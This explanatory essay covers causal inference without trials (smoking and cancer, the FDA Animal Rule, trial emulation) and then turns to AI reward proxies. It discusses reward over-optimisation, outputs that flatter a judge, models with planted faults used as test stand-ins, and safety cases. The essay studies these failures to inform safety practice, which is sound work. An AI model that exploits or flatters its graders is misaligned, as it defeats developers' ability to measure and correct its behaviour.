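If smokers have nine times the cancer risk of non-smokers, a gene that fully explained the difference would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers and multiply the risk at least ninefold. If 5 per cent of non-smokers carried it, at least 45 per cent of smokers would have to carry it. If 12 per cent of non-smokers carried it, it could not explain the difference even if every smoker carried it.

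A real confounder would have to exceed at least one of those minimums. If 5 per cent of non-smokers carry a gene that multiplies the risk by 20, then 87 per cent of smokers would have to carry it to produce a ninefold difference. *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) describes a sharper limit by Ding and VanderWeele. If a confounder is *a* times as common among the exposed and multiplies the risk by *b*, it can produce a risk ratio of at most *ab*/(*a* + *b* − 1). If *a* and *b* are equal, both must be about 17.5 to produce a ninefold ratio.

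*The impossible confounder*, which applies Cornfield's reasoning to COVID-19 vaccines, states the condition too weakly. It requires only that *a* times *b* be at least as large as the observed ratio. By that test, a confounder that is three times as common among smokers and triples their risk could explain a ratio of 9, but the sharper formula gives a maximum of 1.8.

Cornfield's inequality gives the minimum strength a rival explanation would need to account for the link between smoking and cancer. It doesn't prove that smoking causes cancer, because someone must still judge whether such a rival could exist. Cornfield and colleagues knew of no factor that came close. The dose figures made a rival even harder to find, because a gene that explained the 24-fold risk of heavy smokers could be present in no more than about 4 per cent of non-smokers.

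The Royal College of Physicians argued in 1971 that genes could not explain such an enormous rise in lung cancer deaths within half a century. Burch (1977), in *The Biology of Cancer*, objected that recorded deaths had risen at about the same time in both sexes, although women had taken up cigarettes some 30 years after men. Later trends fit the smoking explanation better. In Britain, men's lung cancer death rates fell from the 1970s while women's continued to rise, as expected from their later uptake.

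### Hill's considerations

In 1965 Austin Bradford Hill, who had worked with Doll on the 1950 study, listed nine things to consider before concluding that an association is causal. Much of the evidence on smoking was already in the US Surgeon General's 1964 report. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* recounts that the 1964 report drew on 25 case-control studies and seven follow-up studies. In the follow-up studies, smokers died of lung cancer at 10.8 times the rate of non-smokers.

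| Consideration | What it contributes | Evidence on smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | A large effect is hard for a confounder to imitate | Death rates about 11 times as high |
| Consistency | Many studies are unlikely to share one study's peculiar error | 23 of 25 case-control studies significantly positive |
| Specificity | A link with a single disease suggests a particular cause | Weak, since smokers also die more often of other diseases |
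| Temporality | The exposure must come before the disease | Follow-up studies recorded smoking first |
| Gradient | A confounder would have to increase with the dose | Rates rose from 7 to 166 per 100,000 with the amount smoked |
| Plausibility | A known mechanism makes causation easier to believe | Tobacco tar caused tumours on the skin of mice |
| Coherence | The claim should fit other known facts | Lung cancer increased after cigarettes became popular |
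| Experiment | Removing the exposure should reduce the disease | People who gave up had a lower risk |
| Analogy | Similar causes may have similar effects | Soot was already known to cause cancer |

Hill did not intend the list to be used for scoring. Only temporality is necessary, and smoking causes lung cancer even though it fails on specificity. Some of the considerations are weaker than they look. Twenty-five studies with the same bias would agree with one another, and people who give up smoking may differ from those who don't in other ways that affect their health.

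Researchers later found an ethical way to test part of the question in a randomised trial. The Lung Health Study randomly assigned 5,887 North American smokers with early lung damage to a programme to help them quit or to ordinary care. After five years, about 22 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second had quit and stayed off cigarettes. Over 14.5 years, the yearly death rate was 8.8 per 1,000 people in the first group and 10.4 in the second (p = 0.03). The trial was too small to settle the effect on lung cancer, but it supported the observational conclusion that smoking shortens lives.

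### Treating anthrax under the Animal Rule

In the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, 11 people developed inhalational anthrax and five died despite intensive treatment. Antibiotics kill the bacteria but do not neutralise the toxin the bacteria have already released. To test an antitoxin in the usual way, researchers would have had to infect volunteers with an often fatal disease or wait for another attack.

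The FDA had no regular way to approve such a drug until 2002, when it published the Animal Rule. According to the FDA's *Animal Rule Information*, the rule covers treatments for serious harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear substances. It applies only when exposing volunteers would be unethical, studying accidental or hostile exposures has not been feasible, and no other route to approval is available. The developer must still show in people that the product is safe, and must meet four demands for evidence that it works:

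1. Scientists understand reasonably well how the substance causes harm and how the product prevents it.
2. The product works in more than one animal species expected to respond as humans would, or in one species that is an especially well-studied model.
3. The outcome measured in the animals is clearly related to the benefit wanted in people, generally survival or the prevention of major illness.
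4. Data from animals and humans make it possible to choose an effective human dose.

*Approval of Raxibacumab for the Treatment of Inhalation Anthrax* (Tsai and Morris, 2015) explains how one antitoxin met the requirements for approval. Raxibacumab is an antibody that binds to part of the anthrax toxin and stops it from attaching to cells. Its developer tested it in rabbits and macaque monkeys that had inhaled about 200 times the dose that kills half of such animals. An abstract reproduced by Medbullets reports that 8 of 18 treated rabbits and 9 of 14 treated monkeys survived, while none of the 18 rabbits and 12 monkeys on placebo did. The same dose per kilogram gave human volunteers higher blood levels of the drug than those that protected the animals. More than 300 healthy people took the drug in safety studies.

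Those results compare the drug with no treatment, whereas a real patient would also get antibiotics. The FDA therefore asked whether adding raxibacumab to antibiotics improved survival. Nearly all animals that received antibiotics promptly survived, which left little room for improvement, so the researchers delayed treatment until 84 hours after exposure. By then only 42 per cent of the rabbits were alive. Of those treated, 24 of 37 (65 per cent) survived with an antibiotic alone and 32 of 39 (82 per cent) with both drugs. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and its 95 per cent interval runs from about −2 to 37 percentage points. An advisory committee nevertheless voted overwhelmingly that the combination would benefit patients, and the FDA approved the drug in December 2012.

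The FDA's approval letter for raxibacumab required a study of the drug's effects in people with anthrax and gave the completion date as "To be determined should an event occur". DataLookout's *Clinical Benefit and Safety of Raxibacumab in Patients With Symptomatic Inhalational Anthrax*, which tracks changes to the study's registration, lists it as not yet recruiting. The study's planned start has moved from September 2014 to January 2027. A similar study of another anthrax antitoxin, Anthrasil, has not started recruiting either.

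Even after an attack, the raxibacumab study might not show whether the drug works. It would follow about 100 patients, all of whom would receive the drug, so researchers would have to compare them with earlier patients. The death rate in 2001 was 45 per cent, but with only 11 patients the 95 per cent interval runs from about 17 to 77 per cent. The strain, the dose and the speed of treatment could also differ in a new attack.

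### A drug that worked in animals and failed in human trials

Researchers did eventually run human trials of another Animal Rule drug, although for a related disease. The FDA approved tecovirimat for smallpox in 2018, after the virus had disappeared from nature. In the animal studies that *Monkeypox* reviews, at least 90 per cent of treated animals survived. The worldwide outbreak of mpox, a disease caused by a related virus, then gave researchers enough patients to test the drug in people.

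According to the review *Mpox in Europe, 2022–2026*, four placebo-controlled trials of tecovirimat have reported results, and none found that the drug healed patients' skin faster. The largest, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, enrolled 597 people and also found no reduction in deaths.

*Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques* (Rössler, Aid and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Patients in the human trials started treatment an average of six to nine days after their symptoms began, whereas the animals in earlier studies had received the drug soon after infection. The team infected 32 macaques, treated some from day two, some from day five and some from day nine, and left the rest untreated. Treatment from day two largely prevented skin lesions and treatment from day five reduced them, but starting on day nine made little difference. The lesions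 healed at about the same time in every group, so the human trials' main measure may have been a poor test of the drug.

This explanation is plausible, but the team looked for it after the trials had failed. The drug's manufacturer also paid for the study and helped design and analyse it, and the staff who counted the lesions knew which animals had received treatment. The human trials show that an effect in animals may not carry over to patients who start treatment later, though they don't show that tecovirimat would fail against smallpox, a different and much deadlier disease. None of the Animal Rule's four demands explicitly covers when treatment begins. The evidence for raxibacumab is better on this point because its developer tested it in animals that were already ill.

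Broader evidence on how well animal studies predict human results is also mixed. Ineichen and colleagues (2024) reviewed 367 treatments tested in animals and found that half reached a human study and 5 per cent won regulatory approval. When a treatment had both animal and human studies, positive results agreed 86 per cent of the time. That figure probably overstates how well animal studies predict, because researchers are more likely to try a treatment in people if it looks promising in animals, and early human studies are often small. The 5 per cent approval rate understates it, since companies also drop drugs for commercial reasons.

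### Imitating a trial with medical records

In trial emulation, researchers check observational evidence more systematically by using it to answer questions that trials have already answered. They write down whom the trial enrolled, which treatments it compared and what it measured, then look for similar patients in existing records. Wang and Schneeweiss, in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023), did this for 32 drug trials in the RCT-DUPLICATE project. They used American insurance claims, matched patients on more than 100 characteristics, and registered each plan before comparing outcomes.

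One of the trials, LEADER, tested the diabetes drug liraglutide against placebo. Patients on the drug had 0.87 times the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. In the insurance data, the ratio before matching was 0.57, which would have made the drug look more than three times as effective as it did in the trial. Most of that apparent benefit came from differences between the patients. Matching brought the ratio to 0.82, which removed most of the error.

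Across all 32 trials, the correlation between the emulated and the randomised results was 0.82 (95 per cent interval 0.64 to 0.91). It was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the team could emulate closely with the data and 0.53 for the other 16, though the team devised that division after the project began. In one of the worst cases, a lung disease treatment reduced flare-ups by 15 per cent in the trial but appeared to increase them by 13 per cent in the insurance data. The trial required patients to stop their existing treatment at the start, which the emulation could not reproduce.

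The conditions for these results were favourable, because the team chose trials whose treatments and outcomes were easy to find in insurance records. It also already knew the results of 30 of the 32 trials. For the other two, it registered its methods and produced its estimates before the trials reported, and both estimates agreed with the trials. This is the most convincing kind of check, but the team could make it for only two trials.

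The effects in these trials were also much smaller than the effect of smoking, so Cornfield's inequality rules out few confounders. A confounder that was about 1.6 times as common in one group and changed the risk by the same factor could produce LEADER's entire effect. A study of a small effect therefore depends on whether the researchers measured the right confounders.

### Treatments for a handful of patients

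The FDA has accepted other substitutes where a disease has too few patients for an ordinary trial. In September 2025 it published its Rare Disease Evidence Principles, which cover progressive diseases with a known genetic cause that generally affect fewer than 1,000 Americans. One well-designed study, which may have no control group, can be enough to show that a drug works if there is strong supporting evidence.

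In November 2025 the agency's leaders described a further route, the plausible mechanism pathway, and draft guidance followed in February 2026. It is meant for treatments made for individual patients, such as the gene-editing therapy that doctors in Philadelphia designed for one infant's mutation. A developer must identify the genetic fault, show that the treatment corrects it and compare patients with the known course of the untreated disease. Successes in several patients, each with a slightly different version, can support approval of the general method. Developers must then continue to collect data.

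A comparison with past untreated patients can be persuasive when the disease is predictable. If 95 per cent of untreated children get worse within a year, the chance that three in a row would avoid this without treatment is about one in 8,000, but if only half get worse, the chance is one in eight. An AI catastrophe that has never occurred has no known course to compare with.

### Natural experiments with AI

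AI systems do produce observational data on less extreme outcomes. Incident databases collect reports of harm, many of them from the press, but like Müller's 86 patients on their own, these reports have no comparison group. If 80 of 100 reported incidents involve one company's model, the model could be dangerous or could account for 80 per cent of use. The number of reports also depends on what journalists notice.

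Natural experiments provide a comparison group when something other than users' own choices changes their access to AI. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The usual method compares the change in each group. Suppose agents with the assistant go from resolving 2.0 problems an hour to 2.5, while those still waiting for it go from 2.0 to 2.2. The estimated effect is 0.5 − 0.2, or 0.3 problems an hour, if the two groups would have improved equally without the assistant.

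The real assistant raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average, and by more among inexperienced agents. During outages, agents who had used the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they had it, which suggests that they had learned from it. In another study, Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that share trading fell during ChatGPT outages.

National bans affect many more people, but their results can be hard to interpret. Action by Italy's data-protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks in April 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. In a 2024 analysis of more than 36,000 users, the same researchers found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better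 code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The results therefore depended on the sample and measures. The ban also increased the use of tools for getting round it, so many people in the banned group may still have had access.

None of these studies measured a serious harm. They could detect changes in output because output is common, changes quickly and is recorded automatically. A four-week ban or an outage of a few hours reveals little about effects that take years, and an outage also disrupts people who rely on the system.

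For rare harms to individuals, such as mental-health crises among chatbot users, Doll and Hill's 1950 design may be more practical than a randomised trial with hundreds of thousands of people. Researchers could recruit people who had suffered a crisis and similar people who had not, then compare their earlier chatbot use. If 10 per cent of those without a crisis were heavy users, about 280 people in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of a crisis among heavy users.

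But confounding would be a much bigger problem than it was for smoking. A factor that was 3.4 times as common among heavy users and made a crisis 3.4 times as likely could fully explain a doubling of the risk. Existing mental illness might be such a factor. People in distress may also turn to chatbots before a crisis, so the researchers would need dated usage records and a way to tell when the distress began.

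### Why a first catastrophe would leave less evidence

Smoking was unusually suitable for observational proof because its effect was large and its victims fell ill separately. At the rates Burney cited, about 17 of every 10,000 heavy smokers would die of lung cancer each year, compared with fewer than one of every 10,000 non-smokers. Researchers could repeat the comparison in different countries, for different amounts of smoking and among people who had stopped. The harm developed slowly, but cigarettes changed little enough over the decades that old records could still be used to assess the current danger.

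If the first AI catastrophe affected everyone, there would be no unexposed group, no doses to compare and no risk ratio to put into Cornfield's inequality. Investigators might still establish what had happened from logs and messages, as METR partly did after the attack on Hugging Face. Such a reconstruction can identify the cause of one event and suggest a repair, but it can't show how often similar systems would fail or how much the repair would reduce the risk.

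The proof that smoking is harmful also came only after very many people had died. It was still useful, because most of the deaths smoking would cause were yet to come and governments could prevent some of them. After a sufficiently severe catastrophe, there might be little harm left to prevent.

The Animal Rule is the closer precedent, since it lets a regulator act before the harm occurs. Models with planted faults can stand in for the infected animals, and a developer could test a safeguard on several different models, just as drugs are tested in more than one species under the rule. The requirement for a well-understood mechanism would be much harder to meet. Scientists knew how anthrax toxin kills before they tested raxibacumab, but nobody knows how a catastrophic fault would develop in ordinary training, or whether it would resemble the planted ones.

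## Optimising a proxy that was validated by substitute evidence

Validation can show that a proxy tracked the true outcome under past conditions. Training on the proxy then changes those conditions, because it reinforces whatever behaviour raises the score, including behaviour too rare to matter during validation. How much of the gain in score reflects an improvement in the true outcome depends on how large the proxy's errors can get and which outputs it scores too highly.

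### Choosing the best of 1,000 outputs

The simplest way to optimise a proxy is to have a model write many outputs and keep the one with the highest score. Suppose each score is the output's true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, and the best of 1,000 averages about 3.24 × √2, or 4.58. Value and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that score on average, and the chosen output has an average true value of about 2.29. That is still far better than the average output, and choosing from more outputs would improve it further. If the error's standard deviation were 2, the best score would average about 7.25, but the chosen output's true value would average only 1.45.

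A high score reflects some real quality here because extreme values are rare in a normal distribution. A score of 4.58 is about 190 times as likely to come from a value and an error of 2.29 each as from an average value and an error of 4.58.

This changes if the error has heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but not vanishingly rare. Suppose the error exceeds any number *x* above 1 with probability 1/*x*², so that one error in 10,000 is larger than 100. The output with the top score is then almost always the one with the largest error, and its true value is close to average. The top-scoring output has a true value of about 0.3 on average when chosen from 100 outputs, about 0.08 from 1,000 and about 0.03 from 10,000, even though its score keeps rising.

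*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that both patterns hold generally when the error is independent of the true value. If the error's tails are light enough and the true value has no upper limit, selecting for ever higher scores raises the true value without limit. If the error's tails are heavy and the true value's are sufficiently lighter, the average true value falls back to where it started. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

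The team looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, which score text by predicting human preferences, and found mostly light tails. It also searched for text that one of the models scored extremely highly. Substituting the highest-scoring text it found for 1 per cent of outputs would have raised the average score by only about 0.02. However, no search can cover all possible text, so text with a much higher score may exist.

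In early measurements from 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton had already found over-optimisation in ordinary reward models. When they trained against small reward models, true quality, as judged by a larger one, eventually fell. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in the small models were not independent of quality.

### Errors that favour bad outputs

Suppose that 99 per cent of a model's outputs get exactly the right score, and that their true values have a standard deviation of 1. The other 1 per cent flatter the judge. Their true value is 0, which is average, but their scores have a standard deviation of 3. Neither group has heavy tails. Across all outputs, score and value have a correlation of 0.96, so the proxy would look excellent in a validation study. The highest-scoring of 100 outputs has an average true value of about 2.1, but the highest-scoring of 10,000 almost always flatters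 the judge and has a true value of 0.

Kwa and colleagues give a related counterexample in which the score is right on average at every level of quality, but errors occur only in outputs within one standard deviation of average. They say the true value approaches 0 as selection gets stronger, but it should approach 1, because the better outputs in that range need a smaller error to reach a high score. With either limit, stronger selection eventually stops improving the true value.

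### Limiting how far training moves a model

Developers usually try to prevent over-optimisation by penalising a model for moving away from its base model. The standard penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, Σ *p* ln(*p*/*q*), where *q* and *p* are an output's probabilities before and after training. Suppose a bug adds 10,000 to the score of one output in 100 million. If training makes such outputs appear once in 1,000, the average score rises by 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.01. Choosing the best of 1,000 outputs has a KL divergence of about 5.9.

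Kwa and colleagues prove that when scores are heavy-tailed, a model can have an arbitrarily high average score and a KL divergence from the base model close to zero while being hardly more useful than that model. They don't claim that training would usually find such a model. Capping the score would prevent the problem, but they point out that a trading program with capped rewards would have no incentive to consider huge gains or losses. For the same reason, a cap could make a system indifferent to how severe a disaster is.

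Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, propose a different penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence χ² = Σ *p*²/*q* − 1. It grows much faster when a rare output becomes common. Let *r* be the correlation between proxy and true reward across the base model's behaviour. If gains are measured in standard deviations under the base model, then

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²)χ²)].

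The proof divides the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. Moving the model by χ² can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ² times its standard deviation. Subtracting this maximum from the proxy's gain leaves the part that must be real. In the bug example, if the scores are otherwise exact and have a standard deviation of 1, *r* is 0.71 and χ² is 100. The bound is then zero, so none of the proxy's gain of 10 is guaranteed to be real.

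The bound can also be applied to the flattery example, where χ² for the best of *n* outputs is (*n* − 1)²/(2*n* − 1).

| Outputs to choose from | Average winning score | Average true value | True value guaranteed by the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 4.8 | 0.8 | No gain guaranteed |
| 10,000 | 7.5 | 0.0 | No gain guaranteed |

A developer who stopped when the guarantee ran out would avoid the collapse.

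In a traffic simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded driverless cars for the average speed of traffic, and the cars learned to block motorway on-ramps. This kept the motorway moving but made journeys far longer than under the base policy. With a chi-squared penalty, training on the proxy achieved about 84 per cent of the improvement over the base policy that training on true journey times did. The figure was about 86 per cent in an insulin-dosing simulation but only 11 per cent in a pandemic-policy one. These results are for the best penalty strength, which the researchers could identify because the simulators supplied the true reward.

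Without the true reward, a developer also cannot calculate *r*. Substitute evidence gives only the proxy's correlation with a stand-in, which may differ from *r*. *r* also does not measure trial-level surrogacy, because it compares individual outputs and not the effects of changes. A validation sample can also miss rare errors. If flattery occurred in one output in 10,000, a sample of 500 would probably contain none. The estimated correlation would then be perfect, and the formula would set no limit on optimisation.

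### Corrections that a fixed test set cannot check

The usual response to a flaw in a proxy, correcting it and testing again, can miss new problems that the correction causes. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a penalty on length, because reward models often favour long answers. At the strongest penalty, answers averaged 170 tokens instead of 204, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test held steady. But accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 80 to 84 per cent. Neither change occurred when the model was trained without the penalty.

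The team also proves that scores on a fixed set of audit outputs can't, in general, distinguish a successful correction from a failed one. The proof keeps the proxy, the correction, the audit set and the true reward the same and changes only the model that training starts from. Depending on that model, the correction succeeds, succeeds but also shifts training towards a different flaw, causes such a shift without improving the true outcome, or overcorrects and makes the outcome worse. The audit scores are identical in all four cases, even if the auditors know the true reward of every audit output.

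This is because an audit set drawn from other models may not show which outputs a particular model will move towards. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, not that they are typical. Auditing the starting model's own outputs would give more relevant information, though strong optimisation can favour outputs too rare to appear in the sample.

Lamparth and colleagues tell the four cases apart by comparing the outputs of models trained with and without the correction. They need to know how the true reward changed and whether other flaws, such as overconfidence or sycophancy, became more or less common. It follows almost directly from their definitions of the cases that this information is sufficient, but the standard is hard to meet in practice. None of the 30 published works on corrections that they surveyed reported enough to meet it.

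They also retested a published correction for length. The correction reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04 on one set of prompts, but accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 3.6 points with one of the five reward models. A developer who never observes the true outcome could notice that a model had become more confident but could not tell whether that was harmful.

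### Errors that do little harm or even help

Correcting every error would be unnecessary even if it were possible. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study policy gradient, the usual method of training language models on rewards. In their simplest case, the push towards each output is proportional to

probability of the output × (its score − the average score).

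An error therefore does little harm if it leaves a poor output with a below-average score, because training still won't favour that output. An error in the score of a very improbable output also has little effect if training is short enough. The longer the training, the more improbable the output must be for this to hold. This second result assumes that rewards stay between −1 and 1, which excludes the enormous scores in Kwa and colleagues' theorem.

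Some errors in a proxy reward can help training. Suppose the best output has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1 per cent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30 per cent, and all others have a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.46, so the initial push towards the mediocre output is about 260 times as strong as the push towards the best one. Training can then get stuck on the mediocre output for a very long time. If the proxy wrongly scored the mediocre output −1, training would move directly towards the best one.

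The proofs use a simplified setting with a single prompt and exact gradients, but experiments with real language models gave some support. When a task had one easy and one hard requirement, giving half marks for meeting either could make a model learn only the easy one.

A proxy's accuracy is also a limited guide to how much a model will improve when trained on it. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the improvement it produced was below 0.4 and sometimes negative, even with measures of accuracy designed to ignore harmless errors. Another reward model supplied the "true" reward, so the exact figures should be treated with caution. Still, how well a proxy works may depend on the model being trained.

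### Collecting fresh expert judgement

When experts can judge outputs but have time for only a few, developers can update the proxy as training proceeds. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained models against a proxy grader, collected new expert feedback on their latest outputs, updated the grader and resumed training. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for alignment experiments. A stronger Claude model stood in for the experts.

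Training directly on the expert's scores took around 100,000 graded outputs. The table shows what share of the gain from that training each method recovered, and how many times fewer graded outputs it needed.

| Method | Short stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap grader, never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Rewriting the grader's instructions | Up to 35%, 50 times fewer | About 35%, 30 times fewer |
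| Retraining the grader, with less feedback | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |
| Retraining the grader, with more feedback | 100%, 3 times fewer | 100% |

Rewriting the grader's instructions did little after the first update, and for experiment plans it was no better than leaving the grader unchanged. Retraining the grader worked much better, provided it learned from the expert's written comments. When the grader learned only from numerical scores, the model began to over-optimise within 200 training steps of every update.

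Even the lighter version requires a lot of grading. For experiment plans, it started with 3,000 graded plans and added 1,500 at each update. At 20 minutes a plan, a human expert would need 1,000 hours to grade the first 3,000. The team also ran each method only once or twice, and human experts may be less consistent than a language model.

The expert's judgement is also a proxy. When Ye and Benton trained directly on the expert's scores for long enough, the outputs lost variety, and the team had to choose a stopping point by hand. Fresh judgement keeps the grader close to the expert, but it can't correct errors the expert also makes.

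### Held-out measures and randomised audits

An easier precaution is to keep some measures out of training and check whether they improve along with the score. If the score rises while a held-out measure falls, the developer has a reason to stop, even if nobody can observe the true outcome. If both rise, the developer has a weaker reason to continue, because both may reward the same flaw. OpenAI could not use thumbs-up ratings as a held-out measure for GPT-4o in April 2025 because it had trained the model on them.

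Held-out measures also become less reliable as developers use them to choose between versions, because of the winner's curse. With a standard error of 1 point, the highest-scoring of 20 equally good versions will score about 1.9 points too high on average. Repeatedly choosing versions this way optimises for the measure itself, so developers need a supply of new held-out measures.

When the outcome is observable but slow or expensive to measure, randomised audits can check the proxy after release. Without the audits that Schultzberg recommends, large gains on the evaluation could stop producing real improvements without affecting the results of the remaining A/B tests, which cover only changes with middling scores.

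Audits can be slow to detect a problem. In Schultzberg's customer-support example, about 14 per cent of changes ship without a test. A team that made 200 changes a year and audited a fifth of its untested releases would get only about five results. Suppose the share of useless or harmful releases rose from 10 to 50 per cent, and the team took at least three failures out of five as a sign of a problem. It would have only an even chance of seeing that sign within the year, even if every audit gave the right answer.

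The release rule can also be wrong from the start. In Schultzberg's simulations, rules estimated from 100 past changes exceeded their 5 per cent limit on bad releases 20 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for rules estimated from 400.

### Combining evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a model trained on a proxy, it might combine tests on planted faults, held-out measures, limits on optimisation and restrictions on what the model can do.

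Several weak pieces of evidence can make a strong case, but only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose that one system in ten is dangerous, safe systems always pass, and each of three checks misses 20 per cent of dangerous systems. If the misses are independent, a system that passes all three checks has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of being dangerous. If each check still misses 20 per cent, but half of its misses come from the same tenth of dangerous systems, which pass all three checks, the chance is about 1 in 90.

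Optimisation makes shared failures more likely, because a model that has learned to exploit one judge may also exploit others with the same weakness. Restrictions that don't depend on anyone judging the model's outputs are therefore especially valuable. At Sizewell B, separate safety mechanisms made up for the limited confidence regulators could place in the software. An AI developer could similarly withhold access to certain tools, whatever the model's scores.

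The case also has to cover the model after training. Evidence gathered before a further round of optimisation is about a different model, just as a record of failure-free running gathered before a software fix is about the earlier version.

### Whether to optimise without outcome evidence

The case for refusing is that the developer would be unable to see when optimising the proxy begins to reduce true value. In the flattery example, the score rises from 1.6 to 7.5 as the number of outputs grows, with no sign of where that happens. A developer who never observes the outcome might discover the mistake only through the harm it causes. If that harm were irreversible, the developer would have no chance to withdraw the system the way the CAST investigators withdrew their drugs.

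A strict rule against optimising such proxies would prohibit some safety training, such as rewarding a model for refusing dangerous requests. The base model also has flaws, so leaving it unchanged is not a safe default. In all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, optimising a flawed proxy with a well-chosen limit produced better results on the true objective than leaving the base model unchanged.

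Some limits on optimisation work even if nobody ever observes the outcome. When a developer keeps the best of ten outputs, no kind of output can become more than ten times as common as in the base model, because it has to appear among the ten to be chosen. If the base model produces a catastrophic output once in a billion samples, the selected outputs could include one at most once in 100 million. A limit on the chi-squared divergence from the base model gives much weaker protection against such rare events. A limit of 100 could let the same frequency rise to about one in 3,000.

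The tenfold limit is useful only if the base model is already safe and capable. By the rule of three, showing that its catastrophe rate is below one in a billion would take three billion outputs without a catastrophe, all from realistic use. The limit applies only to single outputs, so it would not cover a disaster that built up over many steps. Choosing from ten outputs will rarely produce something the base model writes once in a million attempts.

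The other responses depend on what people can still observe. Fresh expert judgement works only as far as the experts can judge. Held-out measures can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. Randomised audits can't check the proxy against an outcome that never appears. Safety cases can draw on all the evidence except the outcome, so nobody can test whether their conclusions are right.

Optimising the proxy is therefore reasonable when the optimisation is light, the base model has a long record, and the developer can detect and reverse mistakes. Refusing is better when strong optimisation could cause irreversible harm and nobody can observe the outcome it is meant to improve, because none of these responses can reliably show when to stop.
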